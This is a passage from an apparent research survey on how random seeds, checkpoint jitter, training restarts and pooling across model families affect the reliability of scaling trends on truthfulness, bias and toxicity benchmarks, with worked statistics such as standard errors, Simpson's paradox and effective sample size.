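| Models and occupations | 0.132 |
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |

Ignoring either source of noise made the result look more certain than it was. The smallest p-value came from treating the 60 occupations as fixed, so even 25 seeds didn't make up for having so few occupations in the test. A sweep with one run per model size is less reliable than the comparison in the last row, which averages over 25 models on each side.

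### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues studied models that, like GPT-3 but unlike BERT, predict the next token. They trained Pythia with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters). With the original models, this gave ten seeds per size.

Ability was mostly stable. Larger models did better on four of the eight tasks, with little variation between seeds at most sizes, while on the other four every size was near chance. But models with similar accuracy often got different questions right. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

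κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On two science tests, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models gave the same answer to about 62% of them.

Results were stable across seeds except at the largest size, where two of the ten 410M runs scored unusually badly. Only those two runs had sudden spikes in training loss. A laboratory that trained one model per size would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting such a run at the largest size, though ten runs are too few to estimate that chance well.

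A loss spike gives some warning of a bad run. Statistics of the models' weights could also identify the two bad runs, but reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point a laboratory has paid for most of the run. Without a second run of OPT-175B, nobody can tell whether the loss problems in its training affected its bias or toxicity scores.

The measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable benchmarks, with too few questions or badly written ones, rather than real differences in bias. They may be right, but either way, another run of a single sweep could have given a quite different score. One of the tests was the gender part of CrowS-Pairs. On the full test, OPT-175B and GPT-3's largest model differed by only 2.3 points, with one run of each.

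### Eight runs at 1.3 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu trained a 1.3B model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds to find out whether tests at this scale could tell one model design from another. The tests often could not distinguish between designs.

| Test | Swing between seeds (points) |
|---|---|
| LAMBADA (guess a passage's last word) | Up to 4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Up to 3 |
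| Other tests of this kind | 1 to 3 |
| FDA (retrieve facts from a document) | Up to 9 |
| SWDE (retrieve facts from a web page) | Up to 8 |
| Other tests with written answers | 3 to 5 |

The range of eight draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.8 standard deviations. If these swings are the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, a swing of 4 points suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a swing of 9 points suggests about 3.2. Magnusson and colleagues' 1B models had standard deviations of up to 2 points for some corpora, which is roughly consistent with these estimates.

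Loss varies much less between seeds than benchmark scores do. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of models from 150M to 1.4B parameters and estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. That estimate varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence of how much a benchmark score would change in a second run.

### How run noise changes the TruthfulQA results

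The TruthfulQA trends show how much this could matter. With the original prompt and the answer options hidden, Gopher's accuracy rose from 22.5% at 1.4B to 27.3% at 280B. The test has n = 817 questions. If we treat them as independent samples and call the two scores p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n + 2σ² ]

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. It counts twice because each model is a separate run.

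If σ is zero, the standard error is 2.1 points and Gopher's rise of 4.8 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which would normally count as just significant. If σ is 1.5 points, the standard error grows to 3.0 points and the rise is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of any trend. Nobody has measured σ for Gopher, but 1.5 points is close to the estimate for LAMBADA above.

| Smallest to largest model compared | Scores (%) | Standard errors, questions only | Standard errors, with σ = 1.5 points |
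|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, original prompt | 22.5 to 27.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Gopher, options shown and ten solved examples | 22.0 to 43.7 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-3, written answers | 37.0 to 20.4 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

GPT-3's decline stays above five standard errors. Runs would have to vary by about 5.7 points to bring it down to two, whereas 0.8 points would be enough for Gopher's rise with the original prompt. Gopher's rise with solved examples is as robust as GPT-3's decline, so the disagreement between the two families doesn't depend on the original-prompt result, which is the weakest. That result still matters because it was the evidence that the answer format couldn't be the whole explanation for Gopher's result.

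Both models in each comparison answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would change these figures. If a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, part of the question noise cancels out. With a correlation of 0.3 between the models' results, for example, Gopher's 2.2 would become 2.7, and its 1.6 would become 1.7. Pairing doesn't reduce run noise, so it helps less once the formula includes σ.

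The closest thing to a measured σ for TruthfulQA is much smaller than 1.5. Gao and colleagues took a 1.6B model that had completed 90% of its training and finished the run three times with different data. The resulting models scored 35.2%, 35.5% and 34.7%, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Putting 0.4 into the formula leaves Gopher's rise at about 2.2 standard errors.

But those three models shared their starting weights and nine tenths of their training, so 0.4 is probably too low for fully separate runs. The same paper's scores at other sizes are another reason for caution. Models of 600M, 1.6B and 3B trained on the same amount of data scored 39.2%, 35.2% and 38.1%. A second set, trained with each document's web address added to the text, scored 37.9%, 38.5% and 36.4%. Scores fell and then rose with size in the first set, but rose and then fell in the second. The web addresses and noise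 from the test questions may have caused some of this, but a smooth trend with 0.4 points of noise between runs would not produce jumps that large.

### Seeds and sudden jumps

The formula assumes that variation between runs follows a bell curve. Zhao and colleagues found tasks where it doesn't, because in most runs the model either learns a skill or fails to learn it.

Researchers trained small models on counting and on adding long numbers, with at least 200 seeds at each size, then tested them on longer problems than any in training. On the counting task, accuracy rose smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, even though the data and settings were the same. At many sizes, the addition models split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, but a sweep with one run per size would show a jump whenever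 the runs at two neighboring sizes fell into different groups.

Training only one model of each size can give misleading results. Suppose a small model has a 30% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 50% and a large one 70%. If someone trains one of each, there is a 30% chance that a smaller model will learn the skill and the next size up will not. A plot of the results would then show a drop with size, even though larger models are more likely to learn the skill.

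Zhao and colleagues also saw average accuracy on the counting task fall over some ranges of size, while accuracy among the successful runs kept rising. They suggest that changes in the success rate can produce a U-shaped average. This might explain some of PaLM's U-shaped results in the Inverse Scaling Prize, but probably not most of them, because the falls had already appeared in several other model families.

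To test larger models without training them from scratch, the team took two Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained them further, repeating this 80 times for each mix of data. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the 0.5B models split into two groups on MMLU. One scored near 0% because it hadn't learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models also split into two groups when measured by loss on the exam questions, but not by loss on the training text.

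The skill in question was answering in a multiple-choice format, and several alignment tests depend on it, including Rae and colleagues' usual version of TruthfulQA. A small model's score on such a test may partly reflect whether that particular training run learned the format.

### An effect that changed sign between seeds

A 2026 dispute over "pre-pretraining" shows the risk of relying on one training run. In this technique, developers briefly train a model on artificial sequences of matching brackets before giving it ordinary text. Earlier work had reported that a 1B-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less text to reach the same loss, but that figure came from a single run.

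In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the idea in six languages, with three seeds for each set-up. Of the 48 set-ups at their smallest model size, 20 showed a gain in all three runs and 6 showed a loss in all three. In the other 22, the technique helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

The technique may still have an effect. If each run had an even chance of a gain or a loss, about 36 of the 48 set-ups would give mixed results and only 6 would show three gains. Results in English were also much more consistent than in the other languages, with gains in all three runs for seven of the eight set-ups. But for almost half of the 48 set-ups, a researcher with one run could have reported either a gain or a loss, depending on the seed.

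Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reported more favourable results with models from 500M to 7B parameters and much more text. Their main version of the technique raised average benchmark scores by at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. They argued that small batches had made training noisier in earlier studies. This might also explain some of the instability seen by Riazhskykh and colleagues, who also used small batches.

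Nearly all of these larger comparisons were single runs, though. The error bars show the spread across checkpoints in the second half of each run, so they don't include variation between seeds. The best evidence that the results weren't luck is their consistency across conditions. In 10 of 12 combinations, the technique beat a control that used ordinary text for the extra steps. If the comparisons were independent and each had even odds, a result at least that good would happen about 2% of the time.

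### Do seed effects shrink as models grow?

One could reply that all this matters only for small models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, provide the best support for that view. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that two models, p and p′, gave to every possible next token s. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical:

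KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) × log [ p(s) / p′(s) ]

Later in training, larger models grew more alike across seeds faster than smaller ones did. The smallest models ended about as different from each other as they had started. The 410M models ended more alike, although their five seeds appear to include one of the two bad runs.

The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they were further apart on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. Alignment tests often depend on words the models agreed on less, such as insults or the names of occupations, so the average agreement over all text may overstate how stable the results of those tests are.

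Zhao and colleagues' results are mixed on whether seed effects shrink as models grow. The 1.5B Qwen models reliably learned an exam format that only some of the 0.5B models learned. On a grammar task, however, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while six-layer models mostly scored 100% but sometimes 0%. The larger models had enough capacity to learn a consistent rule, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed. The two bad runs in *PolyPythias* both occurred at the largest size, which is further evidence against a steady decline in seed effects.

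The table shows how far up the repeated runs go and which of them tested alignment.

| Study | Largest model repeated | Runs per set-up | Alignment behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | About 110M | 25 | Gender bias |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 410M | 10 | Gender bias |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | 410M | 5 | None |
| Riazhskykh and colleagues | 481M, without embeddings | 3 | None |
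| Allen-Zhu | 1.3B | 8 | None |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4B | 3 | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.5B, final layers restarted | 80 | None |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.6B, last 10% of training | 3 | Truthfulness |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3B, one comparison | 3 | None |

None of these studies measured how toxicity, sycophancy or calibration varies between seeds. The largest model they mention being trained repeatedly is a 7B Llama 2 model, which Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten times. Zhao and colleagues cite that work as evidence that results on unfamiliar kinds of data can vary substantially between runs even at larger scales. GPT-3's largest model is 25 times that size and Gopher's is 40 times, so the claim that seeds stop mattering for such models is also an extrapolation.

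## Variation between checkpoints of one run

Most size sweeps test only the final checkpoint. A laboratory usually stops training because it has used up a planned number of tokens, whether or not the model's truthfulness or bias has settled. The published score is therefore one point on a curve that may still have been moving:

**score(t) = f(t) + e(t)**

Here t is the number of training tokens so far, f(t) is the slow change in behaviour over billions of tokens, and e(t) is the jitter between neighbouring checkpoints, which has no lasting direction.

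Random fluctuation between checkpoints makes a size trend less certain, but a gradual change in scores can make the trend depend on when training stopped. Suppose a small model's score stays at 40 late in training, while a large model scores 41 after 300 billion tokens and 39 after 400 billion. Scores would rise with size if training stopped at 300 billion tokens and fall with size if it stopped at 400 billion.

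### Fifteen checkpoints of Anthropic's models

The Inverse Scaling Prize provides the most detailed evidence of gradual change during training in one of the 2021–2022 families. McKenzie and colleagues ran the winning tasks on Anthropic's base models, from 1.6M to 52B parameters, at 15 checkpoints each. The first checkpoint came after about 30 million tokens, the token count then roughly doubled each time up to 275 billion, and the final checkpoint came at 400 billion.

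| Task | Smaller models during training | Larger models during training |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect, NeQA, Pattern Match Suppression | Got worse | Got worse |
| Into the Unknown | Mostly flat, with some improvement at middle sizes | Got worse |
| Sig Figs | No general decline | Got worse |
| Redefine, Memo Trap, Repetitive Algebra | Improved | Improved, then got worse |
| Prompt Injection | Improved | Improved, then got worse |
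| Resisting Correction | Mostly got worse, then improved | At 52B, got worse, improved, then got worse again |
| Modus Tollens | Flipped several times | Flipped several times |

Almost every family got worse with size on Memo Trap, but Anthropic's larger models had been improving on it earlier in training. A comparison of half-trained models might have shown a much weaker decline with size, or none. On Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy dropped sharply at around one billion tokens in every model except the smallest, which dropped later. For a while, the smallest model would have looked unusually good only because its accuracy had not yet dropped.

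Modus Tollens is the most extreme case. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that its flips came from its all-"Yes" labels, which magnify any slight shift in a model's default answer. A model's final score on this task may therefore depend on exactly when training stopped. But the timing can't easily explain why small models ended near 100% and large ones near 0% in several families, because accidental flips would not track size so closely.

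These checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish slow change late in training from random variation between checkpoints. Only three of them, at 137, 275 and 400 billion tokens, cover the last two thirds of training. The 52B model's final drop on Resisting Correction could be a lasting change, or it could be partly due to an unusual checkpoint. GPT-3 and Gopher each stopped training at 300 billion tokens, between the last two of Anthropic's checkpoints.

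### The size trend at different points in Pythia's training

Michaelov and Bergen studied the same question in Pythia, using eight model sizes from 70M to 12B parameters and eight checkpoints from 4 billion to 300 billion training tokens. They tested ten of the prize tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, MC1 and MC2. In MC2, a question can have several true answers, and the model passes if it gives them more total probability than the false ones.

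For each task they fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁N + β₂D + β₃(N × D)

where N is the logarithm of the parameter count and D the logarithm of the number of training tokens, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slope with size is then β₁ + β₃D. If β₃ is not zero, the size trend changes as training goes on.

The published t-values (each coefficient divided by its standard error) are enough to determine the direction of the fitted trend at any checkpoint. Every model size has the same eight checkpoints, so the standard errors of β₁ and β₃ are practically equal, and their t-values can be used in place of the coefficients.

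| Task | t-value for size (β₁) | t-value for size × tokens (β₃) | Fitted size trend at 4B tokens | Fitted size trend at 300B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | −10.90 | −2.97 | Falls | Falls |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | −24.72 | −12.02 | Falls | Falls |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −2.88 | Flat | Falls |
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −9.71 | Rises | Falls |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −6.37 | Rises | Falls |
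| NeQA | 0.79 | 2.45 | Falls | Rises |

The fitted trend changes direction on three of these tasks, at about 9 billion tokens on Memo Trap, 20 billion on Pattern Match Suppression and 26 billion on NeQA. The evidence is weakest for NeQA, where Michaelov and Bergen saw no clear pattern across the models. These token counts are rough because they come from straight-line fits. More importantly, all three changes came in the first tenth of training, long before a laboratory would normally stop. They show that the trend's direction can depend on the checkpoint, but they are weaker evidence that it would differ between, say, 300 and 400 billion tokens.

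The TruthfulQA result is more reassuring because scores fell with model size at every checkpoint, and the decline grew steeper over training. Pythia is also another family, besides Anthropic's, in which a separate team found the decline reported in 2021.

Pythia 12B was among the best models on Resisting Correction until its accuracy dropped fairly suddenly late in training. The smaller Pythia models showed no such drop. In Anthropic's family, only the 52B model declined late on this task, and the 13B model did not. A late decline may therefore begin at different model sizes in different families, but with only one run at each size, the drop could also be a quirk of Pythia 12B.

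The results also depended on the choice of questions. In an earlier version of the paper, Michaelov and Bergen used the contest's first-round questions and found that larger models got worse at Redefine during training (p < 0.001 for size × tokens). The published version used the final tasks and added the 12B model, and the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.205).

### Models of different sizes follow a similar path

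One explanation for these changing trends is that models learn much the same things in the same order, and larger ones get further through that order. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using checkpoints from six OPT models between 125M and 175B parameters. They compared the checkpoints by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

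On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, checkpoints with the same perplexity had similar average accuracy, regardless of model size. So a small model at the end of training did about as well as a large one that had reached the same perplexity partway through. Much of the apparent effect of size may therefore be an effect of the perplexity each model had reached.

The direction of the size trend depended on how Xia and colleagues matched the checkpoints. Larger models did better after the same number of training tokens, but smaller models, except the 125M model, did better after the same amount of computation, because a small model can process far more text with it. Nearly all the 2021–2022 sweeps match models by tokens, which is one reasonable choice.

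Some behaviour followed the shared path less closely. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the 125M model assigned high probability and the 30B model assigned low probability. The text was mostly grammatical but often made little sense. During training, the 125M model kept getting better at predicting it, while larger models improved at first and then got worse. The final GPT-Neo models showed the same size trend on this text, so the trend was not unique to OPT.

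Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found even closer agreement in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They studied more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from new models with three architectures and six seeds per architecture. Early in training, a model's predictions mostly matched how common each word is. Later they matched the frequencies of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. After the first 80 steps, the new models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher across seeds and architectures.

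This makes it less likely that two families differ because they learn language in a completely different order, but it is weaker evidence about alignment tests. A correlation of 0.93 still leaves about 14% of the variation unexplained, and Michaelov and colleagues excluded sentences that a classifier flagged as possibly toxic. They also found that one late checkpoint of a 345M model behaved quite differently from the other runs of that model, which no one could have noticed by testing only that checkpoint.

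### How large the jitter is

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary between checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of 1B models varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training. If the scores are normally distributed, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

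They also tested the last 30 checkpoints of the open OLMo 2 models, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score, so 2% is one percentage point for a model that scores 50%.

| Jitter relative to score (%) | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest ending) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
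| MMLU | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Jitter was usually smaller in larger models, but on MMLU it was more than twice as large in the 7B model as in the 1B model. Adding questions doesn't reliably remove it. A test of about 30,000 machine-written questions had more jitter than 300 questions from an easy science test.

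None of these benchmarks measures alignment, so their jitter is only a guide to jitter on alignment tests. If jitter on those tests has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single checkpoints has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, from jitter alone.

| Difference between two sizes | Points | Multiple of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher on TruthfulQA, original prompt, 7.1B to 280B | 2.0 | 1.4 |
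| NVIDIA's toxicity after non-toxic prompts, 126M to 530B | 3 | 2.1 |
| Gopher on TruthfulQA, original prompt, 1.4B to 280B | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, written answers, 350M to 175B | 16.6 | 12 |
| LLaMA on TruthfulQA, written answers, 7B to 65B | 24 | 17 |

This much variation between checkpoints could not have produced the large trends in GPT-3 and LLaMA. It could easily reverse the direction of change between two neighbouring model sizes, so a drop or rise of two points may not indicate a U shape.

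### Restarts and skipped batches

The final checkpoint of a very large model also depends on repairs during training. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts of OPT-175B in two months, and Zhang and colleagues estimated more than 70 automatic restarts as well. Resuming from the last saved checkpoint with the same settings probably changed the model very little.

Their responses to a diverging loss changed more. They restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They looked for restart points after which the activations in the final layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. Early in training they also lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. The changes in learning rate visibly affected validation perplexity.

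Zhang and colleagues describe these repairs for OPT-175B, the largest model in the OPT sweep, and the smaller models may not share that training history. OPT-175B also took longer by design to reach its maximum learning rate, with a warmup of 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, compared with 375 million tokens for the smaller models.

Google's team saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM 540B, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on efficient training. After each spike, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data, as Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM*. Over 20 spikes, that adds up to between 4,000 and 10,000 batches, or up to a few per cent of the data. Unless the smaller PaLM models skipped the same batches, the models in the family did not train on quite the same data. The skipped batches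 were probably a mix of all the sources, so losing them should affect alignment scores less than losing one whole source, though the effect may not be negligible.

Spikes also depend partly on chance. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes two 162M models that differed only in their seed, and only one of them had spikes. Skipping high-loss batches just delayed further spikes, which suggests that they were caused more by the state of the model and optimizer than by particular text. A second run of PaLM 540B might therefore have needed fewer repairs, or repairs at different times.

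*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that spikes of a few steps barely affect performance, but longer ones can push benchmark scores close to chance. A checkpoint from the middle of a long spike would therefore be a very poor guide to the model.

Developers still repair training runs by restarting from earlier checkpoints. For the 375B model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team restarted from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times, once going back 4,217 steps. Much of the instability occurred on branches of training that the team later discarded. Different restart points would have led to a somewhat different final model.

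### What averaging late checkpoints can and cannot do

Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces jitter and takes little extra compute. Heineman and colleagues used 60M models to predict which of two training datasets would give the better 1B model, judged by average score over 30 tests. Averaging checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. It also helped when they extended trends from small models to a 13B model, though not on every test. The prediction error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval, a programming test.

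Averaging the checkpoints' weights, by contrast, creates a new model. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes merging three checkpoints saved before training collapsed, then resuming training from the merged model.

Averaging scores has a cost when the behaviour is still changing, because the average then partly describes an earlier state of the model. It also leaves the effect of the seed untouched. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the jitter and σ_r the standard deviation between runs once jitter is removed. With m runs and n independent checkpoints from each, the average has a standard error of

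√[ (σ_r² + σ_c²/n) / m ]

Increasing n shrinks only the jitter. If σ_r is 1.5 points and σ_c is 1, the results are:

| What the team tests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One run, final checkpoint | 1.8 |
| One run, last 30 checkpoints | 1.5 |
| Two runs, final checkpoint of each | 1.3 |
| Two runs, last 30 checkpoints of each | 1.1 |

With these numbers, a second run helps more than any number of extra checkpoints from the first. Real neighbouring checkpoints are not fully independent because they share most of their training, so 30 of them would help even less than the table suggests.

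Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1B models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and averaged each run's late checkpoints to reduce the noise between them. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Late checkpoints from one run can therefore give a rough idea of which benchmarks have a large σ_r, without training more models. They can't show whether that run scored above or below the average for its recipe, because they all share the same starting weights and data order.

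## How to draw one conclusion from several families

More seeds and checkpoints can make one family's trend more certain, but they can't show whether another family shares it. Researchers who test several families must decide how to combine the results. Plotting all the models on one graph can hide a trend that every family shares, and counting the families that agree can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

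### The case for one family and the case against

Rae and colleagues trained every Gopher model on the same data for the same number of tokens to study size by itself. On a high-school reading exam, the 7.1B model scored 30.6% and the 280B model scored 71.6%, so data alone can't explain the larger model's high score. Comparing Gopher 280B only with GPT-3 175B, which scored 46.8%, wouldn't have shown this, because that gap could have come entirely from DeepMind's data.

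Comparisons between families lack this control, so *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) repeats its pooled analysis within each of two families. The models' similarity to human brain activity rose with size in both Gemma-3 (r = 0.90 over five sizes) and Qwen2.5 (r = 0.89 over six), though the Qwen result depends heavily on the two largest models.

The best argument against relying on one family is that Gopher's TruthfulQA scores rose with model size. The sweep may have measured this effect correctly for Gopher, but anyone who applied the result to GPT-3 would have got the direction wrong.

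Comparing models within a family also reduces differences other than size, but doesn't remove them. Saxena and colleagues warn that recent vision-language models with the same family name can differ in training data, tuning and the part of the network that processes images.

### How pooling can reverse a trend

Suppose two families have these toxicity scores, which are invented:

| Family | 1B | 10B | 100B |
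|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | |
| B | | 10 | 14 |

Toxicity rises by 4 points per tenfold increase in size within each family. But a line fitted to all four models falls by 3 points per tenfold increase, because family B's models are larger and less toxic, perhaps due to cleaner data. If family B's models had scored 16 and 20, the line fitted to all four would be flat.

The pooled slope is a weighted average:

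**pooled slope = w × slope within families + (1 − w) × slope between family averages**

The weight w is the share of the variation in log(size) that lies within families. Here w is one half, the slope within families is 4 and the slope between the two family averages is −10, so the pooled slope is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to fit a separate intercept for each family, which recovers the slope of 4 in this example.

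Real data can behave similarly. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' confidence in many languages with whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. The correlation was −0.97 across language averages but −0.01 within a language. The pooled correlation between toxicity and model size was close to zero, even though toxicity rose with size within Pythia.

Some researchers still fit a single line to models from different families. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) did this for small vision-language models and found that sycophancy fell steeply with size (r = −0.96). The published p-values imply that there were only six models. The fit can't show whether size or some other difference between the families was responsible.

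Sorting models into small and large groups is another form of pooling. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared models of up to 10B parameters with models of 70B or more, and selected the 115 problems out of 1,485 on which the small group did better. The small group's lead on all 115 therefore follows from the selection. Hakim then checked individual families on these problems, which is a better test. Qwen models from 0.5B to 7B scored 62% to 83%, while the 32B model scored 40%. The selection probably inflated the small models' scores, though, so a fairer check would use new problems.

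### How often chance produces an orderly trend

If size has no effect and every ordering of k scores is equally likely, the probability that they line up perfectly in a given direction is

**1 / k!**

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. PaLM's three sizes would line up by chance one time in six. Four sizes would do so one time in 24, and Gopher's six sizes one time in 720. These probabilities double if the researcher would have reported a trend in either direction. Someone who tested 20 unrelated behaviours on three sizes should therefore expect six or seven orderly trends from noise alone.

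A longer sweep can still show a trend if one pair of neighbouring scores is swapped. With six scores, only six of the 720 possible orderings, or one in 120, are in perfect order or one such swap away from it.

The formula ignores how much the score changes at each step up in model size, which often matters more than the order. PaLM's agreement with users rose at both steps. The order alone would be weak evidence, but both rises were far larger than question noise could produce, so the trend could be an accident only if there are large differences between training runs.

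The same counting works when each family supplies one data point. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studied debates among copies of one model. It averaged results within each of seven families and compared the observed association with all 5,040 possible orderings. The rank correlation was 0.89 (p = 0.012). Without Meta and Qwen, the five families were in perfect order, but the p-value rose slightly to 0.017 because five families have only 120 possible orderings.

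### Why five families may count as fewer than two

Agreement between families is most convincing when their results are independent. Suppose k families have equally variable results, and each pair has a correlation of r. The average of their results is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

**effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Five families at r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

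| Families tested | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Adding families soon stops helping if r is high, because the effective number of families can't exceed 1/r. When r is 0.5, that limit is 2, however many families there are.

The correlation is probably positive. Most families were trained on overlapping sets of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, which contain many of the same misconceptions and stereotypes. Nearly all use the transformer design and are trained to predict text. GPT-3 and OPT also share a tokenizer. Testing several families with the same prompts and raters adds another source of correlation, because a fault in the test affects every family. Nobody has measured r for alignment trends, so the table shows only how much it could matter.

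Whether correlation between families is a problem depends on which models the conclusion is about. If a trend comes from training on web text, it will probably appear in the next family trained on web text too. Agreement among the existing families is much weaker evidence about models trained on very different data. Correlation also makes disagreement more informative. Gopher's scores on TruthfulQA rose with size, which is more surprising if Gopher has a lot in common with the families whose scores fell.

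Splitting a family into generations, such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, raises the number of families without adding much independent evidence. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* handled this sensibly by repeating its test with several groupings of the models, and the correlation stayed between 0.83 and 1.

### Putting many families on one scale

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analyzed many model families together while allowing for some of their differences. They collected eight benchmark scores for each of 77 base models from 21 families, then used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the variation. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%, and the top three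 together captured about 97%.

They assumed that each family f converts training compute C into ability S at its own rate:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here θ_f is the family's rate and ν_f its starting level. They also assumed that ability predicts the score on a new test in the same way for every family:

log-odds of the score = β·S + α

The graph's horizontal axis can then show ability instead of size. To give this axis a familiar unit, Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

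Within families, general ability closely followed the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). The researchers fitted the rest of the method to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. On tasks where ability had seemed to jump, this worked much better than predicting from compute directly. The predictions they published in advance were also accurate for later models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

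Those tasks measured ability, and the method needs more care with alignment. It assumes that two models with equal ability get the same score, even if they belong to different families. If there were only one kind of ability and it rose with compute in every family, the trends would all have to go in the same direction, so GPT-3's decline on TruthfulQA and Gopher's rise could not both occur. They could if there were three kinds of ability, because families might improve at them in different proportions. A bad fit could also be useful. If all of one family's models were more sycophantic than their ability predicted, its data or training would be an obvious place to look for the cause.

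In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argued that the method predicts poorly because it fits too many separate coefficients. They gave each family its own level but made all families share the effect of size. This is simpler, but it can't reveal a reversal, because the model assumes that the trend on any one benchmark has the same direction in every family. Their proof that the estimates approach the true values also requires the number of families to grow, rather than the number of models in each.

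Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objected that the main measure of ability is largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that separated ability from size was more accurate at predicting scores on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### One bad model can spoil a fit

The largest study of how well such fits work looked at loss, which is much smoother than most alignment scores. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) gathered results from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They found that including a single outlier model could produce large errors, and that using more compute did not reliably reduce the error in small families.

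The largest model has the most influence on a forecast. If an unlucky run made the 280B Gopher model's score 4 points too high, the fitted slope would rise by about 1 point per tenfold increase in size, and the forecast for a model ten times larger would rise by 3.9 points. The same error at 7.1B would raise that forecast by only 1.7 points.

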